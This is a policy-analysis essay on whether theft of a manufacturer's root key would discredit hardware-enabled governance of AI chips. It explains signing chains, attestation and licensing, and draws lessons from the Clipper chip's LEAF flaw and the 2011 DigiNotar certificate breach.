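# Would one root key compromise discredit hardware-enabled AI chip governance?

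## Root keys in AI chip governance and what losing one would mean

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in an AI chip, or in the firmware that starts and controls it, that reports or limits where and how the chip's owner uses it. Much of the interest in these mechanisms comes from a weakness in export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has gone to an approved buyer abroad, neither the seller nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Built-in location verification would make this kind of smuggling much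 harder.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the proposals into four groups. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. Compute accounting puts meters on the chip that count clock cycles or arithmetic operations. The chip signs the totals so a regulator can see whether a training run has crossed a reporting threshold. Cluster limits cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together. Offline licensing goes furthest, because the chip stops or slows down unless it has current permission to run.

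Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence that existing chips might support after a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, an allowance (10^15 clock cycles in the example, or roughly a week of running time) and a regulator's signature. The chip checks the signature and the identity number, confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used, records that number and starts counting down the allowance. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

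Commercial products already contain much of this technology. iPhones use it to block unauthorised applications, and Intel sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors. But CNAS cautions that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and in export control the chip's owner may be that attacker. Members of the US Congress have nonetheless proposed making location checks compulsory.

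### From a fuse to a signed report

All these mechanisms depend on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key, kept secret, to produce signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A root key is the private key at the top of a chip's chain of trust, in which each link authenticates the next.

The chain starts at the factory, where the manufacturer computes a fingerprint (a short number derived from a longer piece of data) of its public key and burns it into the chip's fuses, tiny elements that can change state only once. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-source hardware consortium, publishes Caliptra, a design for the security block of data-centre chips. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the contributors. In Caliptra, the fused fingerprint is 384 bits long and covers a whole list of the manufacturer's public keys.

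When the chip powers on, it first runs code that nobody can alter. This code reads the firmware and the list of public keys attached to it, recomputes the list's fingerprint, and compares the result with the fingerprint stored in the fuses. If they match, the code uses a key from the list to check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It also compares the firmware's version number with a counter held in other fuses, so that the owner cannot load an old release with a known security flaw. If any check fails, the firmware does not run.

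The checks described so far happen inside the chip. To prove the results to anyone else, the chip needs an identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public account of how this works on a real AI chip, Nvidia's H100. Because Nvidia documents so little, the paper pieces together the chip's workings from patents, driver code and original experiments. Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique device key burned into its fuses. At start-up, the chip combines its fused secret with fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded to derive a second key, which signs reports. A signed report is called an attestation, and on the H100 it contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration.

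A distant verifier must then check whether the signature came from a real chip. It follows a chain of five certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular holder. The device key signs the reporting key's certificate, an Nvidia authority signs the device key's certificate, and the chain ends at Nvidia's root certificate, which is signed with its own key. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because whoever operates the chip could supply a false one. It then checks with an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and finally compares the fingerprints in the report with a list of approved values.

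Reports from Nvidia's later Blackwell chips also trace back to the manufacturer's root key, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for Huawei's Ascend chips, relies on a vendor key stored in the chip's fuses and on firmware that the vendor signs. This reliance on a manufacturer's key is close to an industry norm in both China and the United States.

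### What a thief gets from each key

AI chip governance involves two root keys and, below them, a device key for each chip. The firmware-signing root key determines which firmware a chip will accept. The certifying root key is used to certify the device keys, so others rely on it when deciding whether to accept claims about a chip. A key is compromised when exclusive control over it is lost through theft, leak, extraction or misuse. The effects are quite different for each of the three kinds of key.

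A thief who has the firmware-signing root key can sign firmware that skips the licence check or freezes the meter, and load it onto any chip of that generation they can access. Petrie notes that this could happen without theft, since an employee of the manufacturer could introduce a back door or produce a modified version.

An attacker needs more than the firmware root key to fool a remote verifier. In Caliptra, the unalterable boot code computes a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it, and that hash goes into the chip's certificates. Forged firmware would therefore start normally, but its hash would not be on the approved list. If this works in practice, losing the firmware root key would defeat an offline licence, which the chip enforces alone, but would do less damage to a reporting scheme whose operators check every report and treat a missing report as a violation.

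Someone who steals the root key used to certify chips can fake a device without touching a chip. The thief can generate a new key on an ordinary computer and issue a certificate presenting it as a genuine device's key. The fake device can then report any location and any amount of computation. The rightful holder of the root key can do the same. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the technical design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to produce valid attestations for a fake device, potentially without detection. They could not necessarily read what a genuine chip was already computing. A government that relies on another country's chips may consider such collusion as serious a risk as theft.

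A single chip's key is much less useful to an attacker than a root key. O'Gara and colleagues describe the obvious use, in which the attacker copies the key onto another device, leaves that device where the chip is supposed to be, and moves the real chip elsewhere. The verifier can respond by revoking that chip's certificate without affecting any other chip. The threat is greater if the extraction method works on every chip of the same design, as researchers have shown for several secure processors since 2018, but the attacker still has to repeat the extraction on each chip.

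Only the theft of one of the two root keys would put a whole governed generation in doubt at once. A governed generation is all the chips of one product generation that carry the governance functions and depend on the same root key. Every such chip holds the same fused fingerprint, and every verifier relies on the same root certificate. Theft of the certifying root key could affect more than one generation, because Nvidia's certificate chain has a separate "model" certificate below the root, which suggests that one root can certify several products.

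### Why a fused key is hard to replace

A manufacturer cannot overwrite the root key fingerprint stored in a chip. Chips are deliberately designed this way because an attacker might exploit any method of rewriting it, but a compromised firmware root therefore stays in the chip for as long as the chip runs.

This has already happened to personal computers. In 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI acknowledged a data breach that exposed private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that checks a computer's firmware against a fingerprint, or hash, stored in the chipset's fuses. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted 166 affected products and concluded that anyone holding the keys could sign altered firmware that Boot Guard would accept. The security firm judged that revoking the keys could take years or be "impossible by design". Its founder, Alex Matrosov, explained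 why in Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*: "The hash is baked into the hardware root of trust." Binarly also searched MSI's published firmware for malicious changes and concluded that the breach had introduced none, so the case is evidence of lasting exposure but not of widespread attacks.

Newer designs provide for the loss of a key. Requirements from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, include a way to revoke firmware that the manufacturer has already signed. In the CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra design, the fingerprint stored in fuses covers a list of up to four public keys of the main type, and each key has a separate fuse that marks it as revoked. If the manufacturer loses the key in use, it burns that key's fuse and signs the next release with another key from the list. Caliptra also reserves 32 revocation bits for one family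 of quantum-resistant signatures and four for another. A manufacturer can require one of these signatures alongside the ordinary one, so that a thief would need two keys.

Spare keys have limits, some of which matter more for governance than for ordinary security. The list of keys is fixed at manufacture, so the spares can run out. Keys stored together may also be stolen together, and CHIPS Alliance recommends creating some of them in separate, geographically distributed devices. Revocation is a larger problem because someone has to burn a fuse in each chip. A cloud company worried about hackers will promptly install the update that does this, but a smuggler will not, and the smuggler's chips will continue to accept firmware signed with the stolen key.

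Compulsory updates are the usual answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a proposal aimed partly at verifying agreements between states, suggests that a chip could stop working unless it receives new firmware about every three months. That helps with chips still running genuine firmware at the deadline, but does little about a chip whose owner has already installed a forgery with the deadline removed. Checks by the verifier are probably a better defense against those chips. Caliptra's certificates also reflect which of the manufacturer's keys is in use, so a regulator could refuse reports from any chip still relying on the compromised one.

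Hardening a chip against its owner can make it harder to recover from a stolen root key. In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, the regulator's public key sits in the firmware, so an update could replace it after a theft. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip and hardwires the public key into them, which makes tampering far harder but also makes the key impossible to replace. Anyone who steals the matching private key can issue unlimited valid licences. The proposed safeguards are to require several independent parties to sign each licence and to give different batches of chips different keys. Separate batch keys seem especially useful because they limit how many chips one theft can affect.

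The certifying root is easier to repair, at least in principle. On the H100, the upper certificates come from driver software and the verifier keeps its own copy of the root, so the manufacturer can replace both without changing the chip. It would create a new root and recertify the existing device keys. To do that safely, it needs a trustworthy record, made before the theft, of which device keys were genuine. A registry of chips' public keys could serve as that record, and O'Gara and colleagues already recommend one for checking reports against ownership records. Without such a record, the manufacturer could not tell its own certificates from the thief's. Nobody could rely on reports made between the theft and its discovery, even with a registry.

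If repair fails, the only option left is to replace the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the number that might need replacing at up to millions, though this figure is for flaws in on-chip verification generally.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

The claim that one stolen key would discredit chip governance can refer to four different events, and they have different causes.

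In the narrowest sense, discredit means that regulators and treaty partners stop trusting the generation of chips already in the field. That would be a reasonable reaction to the loss of either root key, at least until a repair, and it is close to a technical judgement. Full discredit would mean that governments, firms or treaty parties abandon the approach itself. A legislature or agency could drop the law or programme that requires the mechanisms, states could leave an agreement that depends on them, or chipmakers and governments could decline to pay for a successor with new keys and better defences.

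None of these has to follow from the loss of trust in one generation of chips. A programme might continue with inspections and sales records while it waits for new chips. A state might leave the programme over a compromise that engineers had already repaired, especially if it believed a rival had misused the key. A programme can also lose political support while every key is still safe.

The timing of funding for a successor could affect how long a leaked key leaves a gap in coverage. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips turn over quickly, with a service life of around three years or a new product generation every two, so an attacker who breaks one generation may have to start again on the next. This helps only if someone is already building governance functions into the next generation. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months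 and four years to build adequate hardware security into their chips. The gap might be short if that work is under way when a key leaks, but if it has not started, the programme's funders could lose patience before the gap closes.

A thief can copy a key without its owner noticing, and people don't abandon a system over a breach they don't know about. The historical evidence therefore comes from breaches that became public, including those of a Dutch certificate authority, widely used login tokens and the UN inspections in Iraq. The questions for each case are which of the four outcomes followed and whether the breach caused it.

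## The Clipper chip and the end of US key escrow, 1993–1999

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones with a built-in way for the police to listen. It relied on key escrow, in which a government or its agent keeps copies of users' decryption keys. Clipper resembles the mechanisms proposed for AI chips because it put a government function into tamper-resistant hardware that other people would own. A researcher publicly defeated that function in 1994, and by the end of the decade the US government had given up on key escrow entirely. If the 1994 defeat caused the government to give up, a single technical failure discredited a whole approach.

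In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the standard commercial cipher of the time. Matt Blaze, who later found the flaw, was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the government's response became public. According to his *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), officials feared that criminals would use the devices to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes the government's codes and does its electronic spying, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to build this into its product and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy a large quantity of the new model, which sold for over $1,000.

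Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad because US law classed it as a munition. The government made clear that it would not license ciphers it could not break, though it would allow exports of Clipper products. The administration called the chip voluntary but hoped that export rights and heavy federal purchasing would make it the standard.

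### How the police would have listened

Clipper encrypted each call with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed and kept classified. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES, so trying every key would take about 17 million (2^24) times as many attempts. A panel of outside experts with security clearances found no faster way to break it. Their time and resources were limited, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress ordered.

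Every Clipper chip left the factory with two permanent keys, a unit key and a family key. The unit key was unique to that chip and as permanent as the fused fingerprint in an AI chip. The government planned to split each unit key into two parts and store one at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury. Neither agency could recover the key alone. Recovering it required combining the parts with exclusive-or, which compares them bit by bit and records a 1 wherever they differ. The family key was the same in every chip.

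The two telephones agreed on a new session key at the start of each call. To give the police access to this key, the designers had the sending chip transmit a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything without it. The LEAF contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with that chip's unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The sending chip encrypted the whole package with the family key so that outsiders could not read it.

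To listen in, an agent would record the call and its LEAF, then decrypt the LEAF with the family key to read the chip's serial number. If the agent had a court order, the two escrow agencies would look up that number and hand over their parts of the unit key. The agent could then recover the session key and decrypt both sides of the call.

The family key was the closest thing in this design to a root key. Someone who stole it and knew the secret method for computing checksums could have made false LEAFs at will and seen which chips were in use. To listen to the calls, they would also have needed unit keys, all of which the escrow agencies held. The National Research Council warned that intruders or corrupt insiders might obtain every key in the escrow system, and that the government needed a contingency plan for such a "wholesale compromise".

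### A false field in 42 minutes

Blaze got his chance because the NSA was surprisingly open with him. After he and a colleague posted a neutral summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of a new plug-in computer card, code-named Tessera, that extended the Clipper design to email and stored files. Officials agreed that he could publish his results.

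Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, examined what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a usable LEAF, and showed that very little did. He ran every test through the card's normal interface, without opening the chip or attacking the cipher.

The weakness arose because the receiving chip could check only a LEAF's checksum. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was genuine. The checksum depended on the current session key, so a LEAF from an earlier session failed, as did a valid LEAF with any single bit flipped. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. When a chip decrypts a random 128-bit string with the family key, the checksum field is effectively random and will be correct one time in 65,536. Ken Shirriff had pointed to the same weakness in an online newsgroup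 in January 1994.

A user could therefore find a string the card would accept by guessing. Blaze's program generated random strings and tested each one on his own card until the card accepted one, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take about 42 minutes on average. Half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, and one in twenty would last more than two hours.

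The user then sends the winning string in place of a real LEAF. The recipient's unmodified chip accepts it and decrypts the message as usual. An agent who later opens the false LEAF with the family key sees a correct checksum, a random serial number, and 80 random bits where the encrypted session key should be. The escrow agencies can't help because the LEAF contains no session key to recover.

The 42-minute search for a false LEAF was too slow for telephone calls, which Blaze thought were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The delay hardly mattered for email, fax or stored files. He built a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background, and calculated that 60 cards working together would find a false LEAF in under 45 seconds. Two people who both wanted to avoid surveillance could more easily have the receiving computer generate a LEAF and feed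 it to its own card, so the sender never had to transmit one.

The government's control over the chip's users failed, but nobody stole a key. An eavesdropper without the government's keys could read no more than before, and Blaze pointed out that bypassing the LEAF arguably made users safer, since it removed one possible target. The nearest AI equivalent is an owner who finds a way to run a chip without a valid licence, or to send meaningless reports that pass the check. Clipper is therefore useful evidence about how a government reacts when it becomes public that users can evade a control, but weaker evidence about a stolen root key, which could also harm honest owners and foreign governments.

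The flaw was also repairable. A 64-bit checksum would have made guessing impractical, but the LEAF had no room for one, so engineers would have had to redesign chips, protocols and applications. Blaze described a less disruptive option that left 16 bits of the encrypted session key out of the LEAF and used the space to double the checksum to 32 bits. The police would have to find the missing bits by trial, which he expected to take a few seconds with the right hardware. Someone trying to forge a LEAF with a single card would then need about five years.

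AT&T and the NSA both played down the finding. In CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), an online news report, an AT&T spokesman said that the problem affected only the experimental card, not the telephones already on sale. He was partly right, because the telephones gave users no direct access to the LEAF and callers could not have waited for the search, but Clipper's LEAF had the same short checksum. An unnamed NSA source told the reporter that the paper was "a major embarrassment" but containable, and promised a fix.

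### What the government did after the flaw

The New York Times reported the flaw at the top of its front page on 2 June 1994. Markoff (1994), in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, called the discovery perhaps the most compelling criticism of Clipper yet. The NSA did not dispute the flaw, but its director of policy argued that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler method. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who had helped evaluate the technology for the government, did not think the flaw undermined Clipper.

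Seven weeks later the administration retreated. In a letter to Maria Cantwell, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, Vice President Al Gore (1994) described Clipper as a standard for telephones and not for computer or video networks. He said the government would work with industry on a new escrow system for those networks. The system would be voluntary and exportable, could run in software, and would not depend on a classified algorithm. Private companies could hold the keys.

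Despite the timing, Blaze's finding does not seem to have prompted Gore's concessions. Gore did not mention the flaw, and the concessions did nothing to address it. Moving escrow into software would, if anything, have made evasion easier. Markoff (1994), in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, attributed the letter to an apparent compromise over exports. Cantwell had introduced a bill that would have significantly relaxed export controls on encryption software, and her district was home to Microsoft (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Gore was trying to address software companies' complaints about Clipper's secrecy, cost and likely reception abroad.

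Opponents of the chip disagreed about how much had changed. "Clipper is dead," the director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Los Angeles Times. EFF's own analysis was slightly more careful, allowing Clipper a small place in telephone security but no future in the digital world. In *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, Leahy (1994), one of the chip's main critics in the Senate, saw "no change in policy" because the administration still supported both key escrow and Clipper telephones. These views can be reconciled, since the administration had stopped trying to extend the chip to computers but still wanted escrow.

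The government's purchasing also suggests that it did not think Blaze had discredited escrow hardware. In 1995, a year after the front-page story, it was seeking 750,000 Fortezza cards, according to the National Research Council. Fortezza was the Tessera card under a new name, and it still used Skipjack and the same kind of key escrow. The flaw may not have mattered much to this buyer, because the cards were for official Defense Department messages and their users had little reason to hide from their own government, but the government still wanted escrow hardware in large numbers.

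*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the Washington think tank New America, makes the plainest case for blaming the flaw. It calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for the Clipper chip. It also shows that the chip was already unpopular. Only two of the 320 public comments the government received in 1993 were positive, but the administration still made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994. In March, three months before news of the flaw broke, a CNN/Time poll found that 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

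So the flaw may have ended a product that almost nobody wanted, although low demand might well have ended it anyway. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the system. By early 1996 it had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 secure telephones, not all of which contained a Clipper chip. Kehl and colleagues write that the government "simply changed tactics", and they don't claim that the flaw ended key escrow itself.

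### From key escrow to key recovery

The system that Gore promised took about a year to appear. In 1995 the administration offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys, up from 40 bits, if they placed the keys with approved escrow agents. Some opponents called this Clipper II.

In its 1996 study, the National Research Council urged the government to encourage widespread use of encryption, opposed any domestic ban and recommended gradually loosening export controls. It blamed much of the hostility to escrow on the conduct of officials, who had developed Clipper out of public view, with little input from industry or academics, and then adopted it despite near-unanimous objections. In the Council's view, the result was a "tainting" of escrow that made a calm discussion of its merits difficult. The approach therefore lost credibility without a breach.

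In July 1996 the administration relaunched the policy as key recovery. Trusted private parties would hold the keys, and customers could use the same system to recover lost keys. In October, as an incentive, it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building products with key recovery. They would have to show progress every six months to keep their licences. Eleven companies, including Apple, HP and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the idea, which eventually grew to more than fifty members. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history that draws on interviews with participants, are unsure how many members sincerely supported key recovery. Still, two years after Blaze's paper, dozens of firms were at least willing to associate themselves publicly with a successor to Clipper.

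The plan also needed the support of foreign governments, because a company with customers around the world could not easily sell products that gave the US government access if other countries would not accept them. These governments were harder to win over. In the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, France backed the American proposals, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds. The OECD's 1997 policy paper did not endorse key escrow. In October of that year the European Commission explicitly rejected it, arguing that people who feared monitoring might avoid online commerce. By then a group of cryptographers, including Blaze, had concluded in a report that key recovery would make systems less secure, more expensive and harder to use.

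The administration then retreated in stages. In September 1998 it stopped requiring a key recovery plan for exports of 56-bit products. A year later it announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on exports of retail encryption of any key length, and it issued the new rules in January 2000. Jarvis and Martin date the end of the policy to late 1997, but Blaze holds that key escrow ended only when the export rules loosened, because those rules had been the government's main leverage.

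### Why officials gave up

Looking back in 2011, Blaze thought that his paper might have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a stronger LEAF. A growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target, and buyers were unlikely to pay for special hardware when software could encrypt their messages for almost nothing.

In early 2021, Jarvis and Martin tried to settle the question by interviewing 11 people who had been involved, including the NSA's former general counsel, Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, the former head of a leading encryption company, and several digital rights campaigners. Most thought industry's fear of losing foreign markets had decided the matter, and none named Blaze's research as the deciding cause. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

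The historians Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical arguments had a minor effect at most. They suggest this was because officials already accepted that escrow might introduce some weakness, and were asking whether access to criminals' messages was worth the risk. They also note that the flaw became public in 1994 and the policy was still active in 1997, so the flaw did not end the policy quickly.

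The interviews call for some caution because only 11 of the 55 people Jarvis and Martin approached took part, and neither Clinton nor Gore was among them. The participants were recalling events more than twenty years old, and the researchers acknowledge that many had a professional legacy or a former employer to defend. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. The interviewers asked directly how far industry had influenced the end of the policy, but when they asked about private cryptographers, their example was Philip Zimmermann, the author of a free encryption program. Nobody called Blaze's paper decisive, but this is less telling than it would be if the interviewers had asked about it by name.

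But documents from the time support the main finding without relying on anyone's memory. Markoff's story about the flaw already mentioned industry's fear that foreign customers would shun equipment whose keys Washington held. Gore's letter, seven weeks later, focused on exports and the competitiveness of American software.

One interviewee, Richard George, a senior technical official at the NSA, disagreed that industry had been a big influence. He thought the main drivers were court rulings and public anger about privacy. In 1996 a federal judge in California had ruled that encryption source code was speech under the First Amendment, which threatened the export rules the whole policy relied on. McConnell, however, recalled that the policy documents sent to the president never treated these cases as material. Jarvis and Martin question whether George was well placed to see industry's lobbying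 from inside the NSA. He may have been right about the public mood, but his account doesn't support the theory that the flaw was decisive, since he also attributed the outcome to other causes.

Stewart Baker, the former NSA general counsel, thought that industry and privacy groups won by joining forces, and that nobody had looked closely at industry's central claim that escrow products wouldn't sell abroad. He thought they might have sold if each country had held the keys for products sold there, but no company wanted to try it, and nobody would have accepted market research from the NSA. Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital rights group at the time, agreed that the claim became almost impossible to dislodge, whether or not it was true. If they are right, an untested forecast of lost sales hurt key escrow more than a demonstrated hardware failure did.

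The technical criticism still had some effect. Dempsey also thought that the cryptographers' 1997 report stopped the government from asking people to trust its expertise, and Blaze's paper had presumably begun to weaken that appeal. Industry's warnings were surely easier to believe once a Bell Labs researcher had defeated an NSA-designed control with a few simple experiments. Most likely, the flaw hurt Clipper's chances beyond the telephone and added to already widespread distrust, while the wider key escrow approach lasted several more years and collapsed over exports.

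Clipper's failure was also easy to recover from, because few people owned the chips, the card Blaze tested was a prototype, and the government could change its plans without replacing millions of devices. A similar flaw in a generation of governed AI chips already installed in data centres around the world would cost much more to fix, and officials might find it harder to dismiss.

### Nvidia's argument from Clipper

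Nvidia revived the comparison in August 2025, when Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and the Chinese authorities had summoned the company over suspected back doors. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses Clipper as the main historical evidence against building controls into AI chips. Some parts of that argument are stronger than others.

Nvidia's weakest claim is that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. In Blaze's attack, the user did the tampering, to defeat police access. The attack is a good reason to expect some owners of AI chips to look for ways around a control, and a good reason not to rely on the chip alone, but it isn't evidence that a control exposes owners to hackers.

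Nvidia has a stronger case when it warns that Clipper created centralised vulnerabilities. Blaze and the National Research Council both recognised that the escrow databases would have been an obvious target, but the danger remained hypothetical. The root keys for a generation of governed chips would also be a concentrated target. However, Nvidia's H100 chips already depend on the company's root certificate to prove that they are genuine, so much of this risk exists without any governance functions. Adding those functions would give attackers, including some of the chips' owners, more reason to target the keys.

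The history best supports the claim that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The public overwhelmingly opposed Clipper before Blaze had published anything about it, and in 1997 the European Commission objected to the access itself. If foreign buyers came to see AI chip controls the same way, Nvidia could lose sales and the controls could lose political support even if no one stole a key.

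It is less clear how far the comparison applies to AI chips. Clipper would have let the police listen to conversations, whereas a location check would show a regulator roughly where a chip is. Customers in the 1990s also had many alternatives. A 1993 software industry survey found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones, as Jarvis and Martin report. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives, so they may tolerate more intrusive controls. Nvidia predicts the opposite, but it has an obvious commercial interest in doing so, much as Microsoft did when it lobbied against key escrow. Nvidia's post gives no estimate of how many sales it would lose because of controls.

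## DigiNotar and the web's certificate system, 2011

In 2011 an intruder gained the use of signing keys belonging to DigiNotar, a small Dutch company. Browsers all over the world trusted those keys, and the intruder used them against innocent people. The case is a much closer match for the loss of a chip's certifying root key than Clipper, because nobody stole Clipper's keys and its own users defeated it.

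When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it needs to know that the key it receives belongs to the website and not to an eavesdropper. The site therefore presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website or device. The browser follows the chain of signatures up to a root certificate and checks that the root is on a list supplied with the browser or operating system. Nvidia's verifier checks an H100 in much the same way, but it relies on one company's root, while a browser accepts many. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of companies in the system in the hundreds. In general, any of them could vouch for any site, so carelessness at one authority could expose a bank that had carefully chosen another.

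### Forty days of silence

DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate, and the Dutch government soon took charge of the inquiry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) dates the break-in to 17 June 2011, when the intruder got into the company's public web servers. By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled through office computers to the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July created the first false certificate. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the certificate servers, where the intruder had tampered with them.

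DigiNotar stored its private keys in a hardware security module, a protected device that signs on request without revealing the key. Staff activated each key with a smartcard, and while a key was active, anyone who controlled the certificate server could have the module sign anything, so the intruder didn't need to extract the key. One smartcard, for the certificates used in shop payments, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, which would have prevented the intruder from using its keys. A chipmaker that keeps its root key in a similar module has the same weakness if the key stays active and an attacker gains access to the computers that send the module requests.

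DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test and it found certificates with no matching office records. The company revoked the false certificates it could find, brought in a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. On 28 July it learned that someone at an Iranian address had been checking one of the false certificates. It still did not tell the browser makers or the Dutch government, although its government contract required it to report serious incidents.

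DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every Google site. From 4 August an attacker used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, most likely by planting false addresses in the servers that browsers use to find websites. The attacker could probably read victims' email and steal their passwords. Many browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's server, which reported it as valid 654,313 times because the standard practice was to treat an unknown serial number as valid. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share an address and some older browsers didn't run the check.

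The large-scale spying began 16 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, so a prompt warning might have prevented most of it. The secret came out on 28 August only because an Iranian user posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was blocking Gmail. The false certificate had failed an extra check that Chrome applied to Google's own sites. In their first letter to parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), Dutch ministers dated DigiNotar's discovery to 19 June, which would mean the company stayed silent for 70 days. Fox-IT's later and fuller reconstruction supports a figure of 40 days.

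### What happened to the company

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, permanently removed DigiNotar within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) cites the company's failure to report the breach, the unknown number of false certificates, and evidence that attackers were already using them. Some of the certificates DigiNotar had quietly revoked were for Mozilla's own site. Mozilla contrasted this with Comodo, a larger authority that had issued false certificates earlier in 2011 but had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Browser makers blocked Comodo's false certificates but continued to trust the company. How much Comodo's size helped is unclear, but its openness gave Mozilla a reason to believe that the damage was limited.

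Google rejected all of DigiNotar's authorities on 3 September, according to its *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), and Microsoft (2011) soon did the same through Windows' automatic updates. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explained that a browser might still accept DigiNotar's certificates after the root certificate was deleted if another authority had also signed for them, so Mozilla marked the company's certificates as explicitly distrusted.

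A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. Its American parent, VASCO, had paid €10 million for it that January (Lamandé, 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V*). VASCO estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, before any legal claims. Revenue from the parent's other business rose 56% in 2011, according to Finextra's *Vasco posts Q4 net income rise*, so the breach that destroyed DigiNotar evidently did not put customers off its owner.

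### What happened to the Dutch state's services

DigiNotar also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme, for services such as vehicle and property registration. At first the government believed these were safe, and it persuaded Mozilla to exempt them. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could no longer rule out a compromise. The government withdrew its trust in the company and took over its certificate operations that night.

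Officials then found that they had no list of which public bodies used which certificates, or for what. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the government's audit service, found that everyone had relied on an outside auditor. That auditor's latest report on DigiNotar dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Dirkx also noted that browser makers decide for themselves which authorities to trust. If they dropped DigiNotar, its certificates would stop working for their users whether or not the Dutch state was ready.

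Microsoft released its update on 6 September but, at the Dutch government's request, held it back in the Netherlands until the 13th. Dutch users therefore went without this protection for an extra week while public bodies replaced their certificates. Ministers reported in a second letter to the Tweede Kamer that the disruption was limited. A few municipalities had trouble with their online counters, lawyers went back to exchanging paper with the courts, and new on-board computers for taxis faced a delay of about six months. The tax authority kept some DigiNotar certificates in use after November, with extra security measures, because it judged the remaining risk to be minimal.

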